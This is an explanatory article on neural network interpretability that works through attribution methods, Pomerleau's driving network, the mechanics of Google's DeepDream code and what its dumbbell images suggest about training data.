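# Tracing a deep network's output to its causes: DeepDream, internal units and training data

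## What it means to trace a network's output back

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a deep network, this arithmetic has many successive stages. A programmer decides the form of the arithmetic, but most of the numbers in it come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Because no person chose those numbers, it is hard to say offhand why the network labeled a particular photograph "cat". Researchers have therefore looked for ways to trace an output back to the parts of the input, the parts of the network or the training examples that produced it. DeepDream, which Google released in 2015, alters a picture to amplify what a chosen part of a network already detects. It is probably the best-known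 product of this research, though it addresses a slightly different question from what caused a given output.

### Units, weights and training

A network's internal variables are called units, and they are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance one number per pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Each later layer computes its activations in the same way from those of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. The layers between the first and the last are called hidden layers. Many image networks apply one filter, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. The resulting grid of activations is a channel, and "unit" can mean either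 a channel or a single neuron.

Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed once training ends. *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, by the roboticist Dean Pomerleau, describes the usual training procedure, backpropagation. Each step presents an input, carries the activations forward to an output, compares that output with the known correct one, and changes the weights slightly to bring the output closer to it. After many repetitions, the network has units that respond to features, which are properties of the input that help produce the right output. A single unit or a pattern across many units may represent a feature.

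A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2)

y = 3·h1 + h2

The expression max(0, …) replaces a negative sum with zero. The weights into h1 are 1 and −1. The weights into h2 are both 1, with a constant of −2. The weights from h1 and h2 into the output unit are 3 and 1. For the input x1 = 2, x2 = 1, both hidden units have an activation of 1, and the output is 3 + 1 = 4.

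### Four questions about one output

Someone who asks where the 4 came from may want to know which parts of the input mattered. Input attribution methods divide the credit for one output among the parts of its input. For images, they usually produce a heat map over the pixels.

The question may instead be about which internal units carried the result. The natural tool is an intervention, in which one changes or removes an activation, leaves the rest of the network as it is, and measures the effect on the output. Setting h1 to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1, while setting h2 to zero lowers it only to 3, so most of the 4 passed through h1.

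In general, h1 has a positive activation whenever x1 exceeds x2. If both inputs can range from 0 to 5, its highest possible activation is 5, at x1 = 5 and x2 = 0. Searching for an input that maximizes a unit's activation is called activation maximization, and a picture produced this way is a feature visualization. DeepDream belongs to this family of methods. The search doesn't use the input (2, 1), so its result cannot by itself explain the output for that input. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, for example, the input that maximizes h1 is still (5, 0), but h1's activation is zero and the whole output of 2 comes from h2.

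Finally, one can ask how the training examples led to a weight of 3 on h1. Suppose that leaving out one example and retraining the network gives a weight of 2.5, with everything else unchanged. The output for (2, 1) would then be 3.5 instead of 4, so the missing example would account for 0.5 of the original output. Estimating such contributions is called training-data attribution. The direct method requires retraining the network for every example, and influence functions are one way to approximate the answer without retraining.

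Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed the methods for attributing an output to inputs, internal components and training data. They argue that these methods still rely on the same few techniques: perturbing something and observing the output, computing a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour. Their framework assigns scores for one given output. It does not cover what a unit responds to in general, because that question involves no particular output to attribute.

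### Why "responsible" is ambiguous

Even a question only about the input has more than one answer in the small network. The gradient of an output is its rate of change with respect to each variable it depends on. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 lifts both hidden units to 1.1 and the output to 4.4, a rate of 4. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 lowers h1 to 0.9, lifts h2 to 1.1 and lowers the output to 3.8, a rate of −2. These rates measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Finding each input's contribution to the total, or the effect of removing an input, takes a different calculation.

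| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: gradient | 4 | −2 |
| Contribution: gradient times the input's value | 8 | −2 |
| Contribution: Shapley value, counted from zero | 5 | −1 |
| Removal: drop in output when the input becomes zero | 4 | −2 |

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input does not divide the output between the inputs. The products, 8 and −2, add up to 6, but the output is 4. The missing −2 comes from the constant inside h2, which belongs to neither input. Removing one input at a time does not divide the output either. Setting x1 to zero brings both hidden units and the output to zero, a drop of 4. Setting x2 to zero raises the output to 6, so x2 had been lowering it by 2. These effects, 4 and −2, sum to 2 rather than the output of 4, because the inputs interact inside the hidden units.

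Removal and the gradient produce the same pair of numbers in this example only by coincidence. A rate of 4 per unit of x1 would predict a drop of 8 when x1 falls from 2 to 0, but the real drop is 4 because neither hidden unit can go below zero. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an input and can be badly wrong about larger ones. Its advantage is that it is faster to compute. As Zhang and colleagues note, one or a few passes through the network yield the gradient for every input at once, whereas removal takes at least one run per input, and an image has many thousands of pixels.

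The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does produce shares that add up. It adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over every possible order. Starting from zero, x1 adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 5. x2 adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, an average of −1. The shares sum to 4, but the 5 does not correspond to any single experiment on the network.

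Removing something also requires choosing what to put in its place, and zero is often not a neutral choice. If x2 had been 2 instead of 1, the output would have been 2, so the actual value of x2 raised the output by 2 relative to that alternative. It lowered the output by the same amount relative to zero, so even the sign of the credit depends on the comparison. For a photograph, the replacement might be black pixels, a blurred copy or an average image, and the heat map may change accordingly. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between such a reference and the actual input, requires the same choice.

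In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, and that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed until one specifies what the attribution should measure. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the inputs in the same order of importance. They also warn against reading the scores as causal effects in the world. Setting x2 to zero shows what this network computes when x2 is zero and x1 is unchanged. If x1 and x2 tend to change together outside the network, a real change in x2 could have a different effect on the output.

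### Every weight in view: Pomerleau's driving network

These difficulties arise even when every number in a network is visible. We can see all six of the small network's weights and its constant, and the owner of any network can inspect its numbers in the same way. It was already plain in 1991 that complete access can still leave a person without an explanation. Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a network to steer a vehicle. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts that, after a few minutes of learning from his driving, the system steered well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel.

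The network was tiny by present standards, with 960 input units for a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, four hidden units, 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and 3,960 connections. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) traced the fault to the grass beside the road. The training stretch was less than two miles long, and grass filled the left edge of the view throughout. The grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image, which grew as the vehicle drifted left. Because the triangle's size was a good guide to how far to turn right, training gave large weights to the pixels there and little weight to the middle and bottom of the picture. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. On test images with a guardrail in the same spot, the network's steering error more than doubled.

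According to the magazine, Pomerleau discovered this only by testing the network's responses to many different images. The thesis gives the weights a larger role and includes diagrams that clearly show the heavy connections from the upper corners. Both accounts may well be right, but the diagrams show only that those pixels matter. One has to know what the training images contained to tell that the pixels represented grass, and what the images lacked to understand why the weights became dangerous.

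Pomerleau's repair supports the diagnosis. He trained a network on the same images but altered three in every four presentations, recolouring existing patches or adding artificial ones, mostly towards the upper corners. The trained network had weak connections from those corners. It crossed the bridge that had stopped the earlier network after about four miles, and drove 21.2 miles on the same highway. Because the patches imitated passing cars as well as roadside barriers, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the grass. Adding random speckle to the whole image made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass as the clearest thing in view.

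Pomerleau reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network he had trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left. His networks tended to rely on any feature that consistently accompanied correct steering.

Reading weights worked as well as it did here because the inputs form a picture and there is only one hidden layer, so a unit's incoming weights can be shown as an image. But Pomerleau found that this gave only a "gross explanation" of what individual units did. In another of his networks, two of the four hidden units seemed harmful because they suppressed the correct steering direction for almost every position of the road. Recording what made one of them active was little help, since it responded to a wide range of roads. Their purpose became clear only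 when he multiplied their activations by their outgoing weights for a *wrong* steering direction and found that they suppressed wrong answers. Even in a network with four hidden units, knowing what a unit responded to was not enough to tell what it contributed, and its contribution depended on which output he examined.

Modern networks have millions of weights or far more. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept that the full set of weights and operations is in one sense a complete description of a network, but argue that having it is not enough to understand how the network tells a cat from a dog. They think understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although the game can go in 255,168 ways, but nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. They suspect that networks that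 do complicated things well may also have no short description that still works. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that there is no guarantee of a satisfying account of every network, but that it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations.

Pomerleau's finding about the grass is a description of that shorter kind. One sentence about a dark triangle replaces several thousand numbers and is enough to predict trouble on a bridge. To predict how far the wheel will turn on an ordinary bend, one would still have to run the network.

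## How DeepDream works

Pomerleau's method of showing weights as a picture doesn't work for units deep in a network, because their weights connect only to other units. One alternative is to search for an image that makes the unit respond. DeepDream developed from earlier searches of this kind, which use the same backward pass as training but keep the weights fixed and change the pixels.

### Precursors

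Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the term activation maximization. They wanted to know what units in the second and third hidden layers compute. One could look through a dataset for the images that activate a unit most, but they pointed out that this does not show which part of each image matters or what the images have in common. They treated the question as an optimization problem instead:

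x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the length of the image vector, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Fixing the length at ρ stops the search from raising the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. The search starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, rescales the image to the fixed length, and repeats. Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, since the activation may have several peaks.

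Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a far larger network, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximized the units of the last layer, each of which gives the score for one class:

maximize S(I) − λ‖I‖²

S(I) is the class score for the image I, and λ sets the penalty for extreme pixel values. The search began with an image of zeros, so no particular photograph went into the result. (The same paper used gradients to make heat maps of individual photographs, a separate method.)

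In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) investigated how much information about a photograph remains at a given layer. They recorded the layer's activations for the photograph and then, starting from random noise, searched for an image with matching activations. In the small network of the previous section, only the input (2, 1) produces hidden activations of 1 and 1. The inputs (1, 2), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all produce activations of 0 and 1, so the rest of the network computes the same result for all three. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of a real image classifier kept photographically accurate information.

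Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer on Google's SafeSearch team in Zurich who studied neural networks outside his official duties, started from these Oxford papers. In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller recounts that Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on 18 May 2015, wrote the code, and posted several pictures on an internal Google site before going back to bed. He made the first picture from a photograph of a cat. The network had been trained on many more dogs than cats, and the cat in the resulting picture had extra pairs of eyes on its head and haunches and dog-like features all over its body.

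Mordvintsev kept the network's connections fixed and changed only the image, as the Oxford papers and Erhan's had done. Miller mistakenly credits him with this idea and writes that the Oxford group had adjusted the connections. Mordvintsev differed from Mahendran and Vedaldi in his objective, looking for an image that increased a layer's activations rather than one that reproduced them.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made the method public in June with *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. On 1 July the three engineers released the code in *DeepDream*, so that anyone could supply a picture and choose a layer. The code is still available in Google's *deepdream* repository, which the company archived in December 2023.

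### One step of the released code

The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014 and that also goes by the name GoogLeNet. This copy had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Unless the user picks another layer, the program works on inception_4c, about halfway through the network. A single step runs as follows:

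1. The program shifts the picture by a random amount, up to 32 pixels horizontally and up to 32 vertically.
2. It runs the picture forward through the network as far as inception_4c and stops there.
3. It copies the layer's activations into the place that holds the starting signal for the backward pass.
4. It passes that signal back to the pixels, which yields a number g for each colour value of each pixel.
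5. It multiplies every g by 1.5, divides by the average size of g (ignoring signs), and adds the result to the picture.
6. It undoes the shift and cuts off any value below 0 or above 255, the limits of an ordinary digital image.

The copying in step 3 looks arbitrary. In training, the backward pass starts from the error at the output. Here it starts from a hidden layer, and the signal is simply whatever the layer has just computed. Guerzhoy (2016), in *Deep Dream*, a set of slides for a University of Toronto course, calls this "a hack" and says that it is "not the gradient at all". It is, however, the exact gradient of a simple quantity. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the activations in the layer, and let

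L = ½(a₁² + a₂² + …)

This is half the squared length of the activation vector. The derivative of ½a² is a, so a small increase in one activation raises L at a rate equal to that activation. By the chain rule, the effect of a pixel x on L is

∂L/∂x = a₁·∂a₁/∂x + a₂·∂a₂/∂x + …

The backward pass computes this sum when its starting signal is a₁, a₂ and so on. Guerzhoy's remark would be right if the aim were to maximize the plain sum of the activations, because the correct starting signal would then be 1 for every unit. His summary of the effect, "make the rich get richer", is accurate because a unit with an activation of 10 is weighted ten times as heavily in the change to the pixels as a unit with an activation of 1.

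The notebook describes the objective as the length of the activation vector, without the squaring and halving. The gradient of the length is the gradient of L divided by the length, so the two gradients point the same way and differ only in size. Step 5 divides the gradient by its average size, which cancels this difference, so both objectives produce the same picture.

Because of the division in step 5, each update to the image also changes the colour values by the same average amount, 1.5 before the cut-off in step 6, whether the layer responds strongly or weakly. On a scale of 0 to 255, one such change is hard to notice, but the program makes many of them.

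### The same step on the small network

In the small network, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2). We can work through one DeepDream step by hand, using these two units as the chosen layer. At the input (2, 1), both activations are 1. h1 increases fastest in the direction (1, −1), and h2 in the direction (1, 1). We weight each direction by its unit's activation and add the results to get the gradient, (2, 0). The average size of its entries is 1, so the step is 1.5 times the gradient, or (3, 0). The new input is (5, 1), where both activations are 4.

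| Input | h1 and h2 | Gradient | Input after one step | h1 and h2 after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 and 1 | (2, 0) | (5, 1) | 4 and 4 |
| (1, 2) | 0 and 1 | (1, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | 0 and 4 |
| (2, 1.5) | 0.5 and 1.5 | (2, 1) | (4, 2.5) | 1.5 and 4.5 |

At (1, 2), only h2 is active. The signal for h1 is its activation, which is zero, so h1 has no influence on the step. Even a positive signal would be blocked because, as Simonyan and colleagues explain, the backward pass through a unit of the form max(0, …) transmits the signal only if the sum inside is positive. After the step, h2 has grown from 1 to 4 and h1 is still zero. Activation maximization can behave differently from the same starting point. Erhan and colleagues maximized the sum before the max function, and for h1 that sum rises in the direction (1, −1) from any input. Maximizing h1's sum would therefore create a pattern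 that the input (1, 2) doesn't contain, whereas DeepDream amplifies the pattern already there.

The last row of the table shows that the more active unit gains more. h2 starts three times as high as h1 and gains 3, while h1 gains 1. If the program had maximized the sum of the two activations, the step would have led to (5, 1.5) and both units would have gained 3. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes DeepDream as activation maximization for all the units of a layer at once. This is a little misleading because, although all the units take part in the calculation, silent units contribute nothing and faint ones contribute little.

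Amplifying what is present can still produce things that nobody would have found in the original photo. In a large network, many units depend on the same pixels, so a change that raises one unit also alters the sums inside others. Some of those sums may rise above zero, and the next step then amplifies those units too. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a cloud that looks faintly like a bird. The first pass makes it slightly more birdlike, the layer then responds more strongly to it, and after enough passes a detailed bird appears.

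The patterns that grow depend on the layer. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that low layers add strokes and simple ornament, because their units respond to edges, and that higher layers add complicated shapes and sometimes whole objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, saw a similar progression when they used another network to apply a version of the method to a photograph of a red fox. The first block of layers only saturated the colours. A later layer brought out long lines, one further up round shapes, and the last layer before the fully connected ones the fox's head. The fully connected layers filled the picture with mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background.

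They called their version caricaturization. It differs from Google's code only in weighting each unit by its activation for the original photograph throughout, whereas Google's code measures the activations again at every step. Both methods take their first step in the same direction. After that, caricaturization keeps exaggerating what the original photograph contained, while DeepDream also exaggerates its own additions.

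### Keeping the picture readable

When a program changes pixels only to raise an activation, people often can't interpret the resulting image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that began as random noise and was optimized for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. They also cite a picture of a school bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" after only slight changes, which shows that the problem can be less obvious when the search starts from a photograph. In both cases the search produces the high output it was designed to find, but a person can learn very little from the picture.

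The usual remedy is an image prior, a constraint that favours pictures with some property of ordinary photographs. The simplest limits the range of pixel values, as the penalty in Simonyan's formula does. Another favours smoothness. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 paper subtracted total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, from the score. In its standard form, this left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but washed out the edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), which appeared in the same month as Google's blog post, introduced several more constraints, including slightly blurring the picture as the search proceeds.

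Priors make pictures easier to read. In their 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people unfamiliar with this research pairs of reconstructions made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one, and asked which picture's content was easier to understand. Using at least a weak prior was preferable at every layer tested, and a strong one was clearly better for very deep layers. However, the participants were judging legibility, and a legible picture is not necessarily faithful.

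A prior can move the picture away from what the unit responds to most. Suppose that x1 and x2 are neighbouring pixels with values between 0 and 5. The unit h1 measures the contrast between them, so its activation is highest at (5, 0). Subtracting a smoothness penalty of a quarter of the squared contrast lowers the best contrast from 5 to 2, because the penalty acts on what h1 measures. The same penalty leaves the best input for h2, which measures total brightness, at (5, 5). In a real network, the effects of the prior and the unit are harder to tell apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed large green regions in some of their reconstructions and argued that these came from the network, because their prior treated all colours alike. That argument is reasonable for colour, but it wouldn't work for smooth outlines, which the prior favours.

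Google's released code contains no smoothness penalty. It normally starts from a photograph, so the image already has realistic texture and colours, and the cut-off in step 6 limits the range of values. Otherwise, the code relies on the random shifts and on working at several sizes.

The shifts, which later papers call jitter, compensate for unevenness in the backward pass. Early layers sample the picture on a coarse grid, so the backward pass is uneven from one pixel to the next. If the picture stayed still, this unevenness would build up in the same places. Shifting the picture at every step spreads it over different pixels, so it tends to average out. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who took the technique from Google, report generally crisper images, although their shifts were much smaller, at most a quarter of the distance between neighbouring positions in the layer. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*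 (2016) also credits Mordvintsev with introducing jitter and confirms the gain in sharpness, but adds that jitter does not fix unnatural colours or the repetition of fragments that never form a sensible whole. Other priors have the same weakness. According to Nguyen and colleagues, they match only the local statistics of photographs, so a picture made for "bell pepper" may show scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one.

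The program works on the picture at several sizes so that it can add large patterns as well as small ones. A unit in a given layer responds to a patch of a fixed number of pixels, which limits the size of the shapes it adds. On a large photograph, they would all look small. The program therefore makes three reduced copies, each smaller than the last by a factor of 1.4, and starts with the smallest. For the notebook's example, a photograph of the sky 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high, the smallest copy is about 373 by 210. The program takes ten steps on it, subtracts the reduced photograph to isolate the added details, enlarges them by 1.4, and adds them to the next larger copy. It repeats this at each larger size and finishes with ten steps at full size, for 40 steps in all.

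By then the patterns from the smallest copy are about 2.7 times their original size, and newer, finer patterns lie on top of them. Miller describes the result as large and small catlike creatures side by side in the same picture. The photograph does not blur because the program enlarges only the added details and combines them with a fresh copy of the photograph at each size.

None of these settings is essential to the method. The *Deep Dream* tutorial for Keras, a widely used programming library, uses a later Inception network, amplifies four layers at once with a different weight for each, and takes 20 steps at each of three image sizes. The programmer's choices can therefore make two DeepDream pictures of the same photograph look very different.

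### The zoom loop and the guide image

Many of the best-known pictures come from repeating this procedure. The notebook runs all 40 steps, saves the picture, zooms in by cropping 5% from its width and height, and feeds the result back in. It does this 100 times. By the last frame, the whole width of the picture corresponds to about six pixels of the original photograph. According to the notebook, the original becomes irrelevant after a while, and random noise works just as well as a starting point. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise to make the pictures they called "dreams", using a network trained on photographs of places.

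According to the notebook, some patterns also turn up more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction". A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a repeated process ends up in the same place. If DeepDream has such basins, the frequent patterns are those that amplification tends to settle into. They need not be the ones that matter most when the network classifies photographs.

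The notebook also includes a guided version, which adds variety by letting a second picture influence what appears in the main one. The program runs this guide, for instance a photograph of flowers, through the network and stores the activations at each position of the chosen layer. For each position in the main picture, it then finds the guide position with the most similar activations. It measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies the two sets of activations unit by unit and adds up the results. In step 3, the program starts the backward pass from the activations at the best-matching guide positions instead of the picture's own. This is again an exact gradient, now of the sum of the best dot products over all positions.

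Suppose the small network's main input is (2, 1) and its guide is (1, 2). The guide produces activations of 0 for h1 and 1 for h2, so only h2 receives a signal. The gradient is (1, 1), and one step moves the main input to (3.5, 2.5), where h1 is still 1 and h2 has risen to 4. Without the guide, both units would have risen to 4.

The guide thus selects among the responses that the picture already produces and cannot directly start a missing one. If (1, 2) is the main input and the guide activates only h1, the signal stops at h1's max function and nothing changes. *Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity* (2018) accordingly describes guided pictures as picking up the guide's shapes and textures that resemble their own. It also tries a variant that minimizes the distance between the two sets of activations instead of maximizing their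 dot product. The distance reaches its minimum when the two sets match, whereas the dot product can keep increasing as the activations grow.

### Two procedures under one name

Google's blog post presented two procedures. In the first, a person picks a class such as "banana", and a program starts from random noise and changes it until the network's score for that class is high. A prior requires neighbouring pixels to be correlated. This is the class-image method of Simonyan and colleagues with a different prior. Google's version produced the pictures of dumbbells with arms attached, which raised questions about the training data.

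In the second procedure, a person supplies a photograph and picks a layer, and the program amplifies whatever that layer detects, without anyone choosing the object. The post describes this as telling the network, "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" In the post's examples, horizons turned into towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The code that Google released two weeks later implements this procedure.

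News reports tended to conflate the two methods. The Guardian quoted the banana passage to explain how the hallucinatory landscapes were made. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google builds neural network, makes it hallucinate* first described a photograph in a feedback loop, then gave the banana as the example. According to Gizmodo's *Artificial Neural Networks Can Daydream* (2015), the most elaborate pictures came from using a network that specialized in arches to generate arches, and then more arches. The amplified pictures were made without naming any object to draw, but a reader of these accounts would suppose that every such picture shows how the network represents some named thing.

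Researchers have used the name loosely too. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) note that people sometimes call activation maximization "deep dream", but they distinguish activation maximization from caricaturization. *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024), a mathematical treatment of neural networks, describes "deep dreaming" as usually presented as maximizing a particular activation in the last layer, which is the banana procedure. In this article, DeepDream means amplifying a layer, as in the released code.

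Both procedures address one of the four questions in the previous section, namely what units respond to. A class image shows this for a single output unit, and the same search can also produce images for individual hidden units. For class images, Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw class score, because a search that maximizes the class probability can succeed merely by lowering the scores of other classes. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike. Such an image may show what the unit responds to without showing what distinguishes its class from others.

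Amplification acts on a whole group of units at once, and only on those that the photograph has activated. The resulting picture gives a rough idea of what kind of feature the layer detects, but it does not show which unit added which shape. Neither procedure measures how much each part of a photograph contributed to its label or identifies which training examples shaped the weights.

Neither of them identifies the units behind a particular classification, either. DeepDream doesn't because, in step 2, the program stops at the chosen layer and never computes a label. At (2, 1) in the small network, h1 supplies 3 of the output of 4, but DeepDream treats h1 and h2 identically because both have an activation of 1. If we changed the outgoing weights from 3 and 1 to 0 and 100, the output would depend entirely on h2, but DeepDream would still go from (2, 1) to (5, 1).

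A class image does depend on the outgoing weights, but not on any particular input. In the small network, with the same input limits as before, the class image is (5, 0), which also maximizes h1. It doesn't explain the output for (1, 2), which comes entirely from h2.

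## What DeepDream's dumbbell images suggested about the training data

Generated pictures can raise suspicions about the photographs used to train a network. For a 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures for several classes, partly to check whether a network had learned the right features. A fork, for instance, needs a handle and two to four tines, while its colour and size shouldn't matter. The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The engineers concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from the person lifting it, and they guessed at the reason: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

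The post uses the pictures to draw a conclusion about the network, and then uses that conclusion to suggest something about the training photographs. The arms are plainly visible in the pictures. An arm probably raises the network's score for "dumbbell", because the search favours changes that raise the score, but the post reports no attempt to erase an arm and measure the score again. The claim about the training photographs is conjecture, which the engineers acknowledged by writing "maybe". They gave no count of photographs with and without arms, and they reported no retraining.

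### Animals and buildings

The same post contains another clue that training data shape these pictures. When the engineers applied DeepDream to a cloudy sky using a network trained mostly on photographs of animals, animals appeared in the sky. The "dreams" they made with a network trained on photographs of places showed buildings. Both networks had the InceptionV1 design, so the difference in their training data is the obvious explanation.

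This comparison is better evidence than the dumbbell pictures because the training data differed between the two cases. It is also much coarser, because the two collections differed in both photographs and labels, so the comparison doesn't show which group of photographs produced any particular shape. The starting picture also affected what appeared, since horizons filled with towers while birds appeared among leaves.

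According to Miller, ImageNet includes 118 breeds of dog, which would help explain the canine features in Mordvintsev's first picture. The breed labels may have contributed as well as the number of dog photographs. A network that has to tell 118 breeds apart needs units that respond to small differences between dogs, and DeepDream can amplify all of these units. If the same photographs had all been labelled "dog", the network might have learned fewer of them.

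### What separates a class from the others

Training rewards a classifier for telling classes apart, which doesn't require it to learn what a typical member of each class looks like. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed how different these two abilities can be. They searched for images that AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, would label with high confidence. Their main method imitated evolution. A program repeatedly picked an image from its collection, altered it at random, and kept the result if AlexNet's confidence for some class was higher than for any earlier image in that class.

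This search had two versions. When the program altered each pixel independently, the median confidence across classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. In the other version, a small auxiliary network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. These images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs, but a person who did not know the intended class would not have guessed it. The auxiliary network was capable of better pictures, since networks of the same kind had produced recognizable objects on a website where people chose which images to develop further.

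Once people knew the class, they could often see how the image was connected to it. The "starfish" image combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search needs to produce only features that distinguish a class from others. Those features need not be part of the object itself, as with the water in the "starfish" image and the arms in DeepDream's dumbbell images.

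A made-up example shows why this weakens the guess about the photographs. Suppose arms appear in 30% of the dumbbell photographs and 1% of the others. An arm then multiplies the odds that a picture belongs to the dumbbell class by 30. Suppose also that a plain wall appears in 90% of the dumbbell photographs and 60% of the others. Walls are three times as common as arms in the dumbbell photographs, but a wall multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the network's scores roughly follow these odds, a search for an image with a high dumbbell score will add an arm, even though 70% of the dumbbell photographs have none.

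Some of what the search finds is also specific to one network. Nguyen and colleagues tried the patterned images on a second network of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. The two networks gave the same label to about 64% of the images. For AlexNet and InceptionV1, which have different designs, the figure was about 20%. If several independently trained networks all produced dumbbells with arms, that would be better evidence about their shared training photographs than pictures from one network.

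In the same experiment, AlexNet's confidence was unusually low for the images evolved for dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a network trained on so many of these animals may be harder to fool, or that an image can't easily score highly for one kind of spaniel without also scoring highly for another. Having many dogs in the training data could therefore fill DeepDream pictures with dogs and also make it harder to find a high-confidence image for a single breed.

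### Priors and units with several preferred images

The image prior may also have influenced the dumbbell pictures, because requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated favours broad areas of similar colour. The prior is not specific to arms, and the engineers used it for bananas too, so it is unlikely to have produced the arms by itself. But it could have favoured an arm, with its large area of skin, over a smaller detail that raised the score just as much.

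A unit may also respond to several different kinds of image, which one picture cannot represent. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune looked for these kinds separately. For each class, they sorted about 1,300 training photographs into ten groups by the activations each produced late in the network. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and started activation maximization from this blurry average instead of random noise. For the "grocery store" unit, they obtained rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot.

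Their pictures for "fishing reel" are closer to the dumbbell case. Some show a reel on a white background, while others show people fishing at sea. Someone who had seen only the pictures of people might have wrongly guessed that the training data had no pictures of a reel by itself. A dumbbell unit could likewise respond both to a dumbbell in someone's hand and to one on a plain background.

Starting from an average of training photographs introduces its own bias, since the final picture may keep traces of that average. The network also may not assign the final picture to the intended class. Its top labels for two of the "grocery store" pictures were "custard apple" and "fig".

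### Ways to test the guess

Counting arms in the training photographs would be the most direct check. One photograph of a dumbbell alone on the floor would disprove the claim that the network never saw a dumbbell without an arm, but comparing how often arms appear with dumbbells and with other objects would be more useful. *ImageNet-X* (2023) provides only part of this information. Its human annotations include whether a person partly blocks the object, but someone can hold a dumbbell without blocking it. The annotations cover ImageNet's validation set, which researchers keep separate from training, and 12,000 randomly chosen training photographs, or only about 12 per class.

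To find out what the network had learned from the photographs, which a count would not show, one could test it on images of dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells. If it labelled a dumbbell on the floor correctly, an arm would not be necessary for the label. If it also labelled an arm alone "dumbbell", an arm would be sufficient even though it was not necessary.

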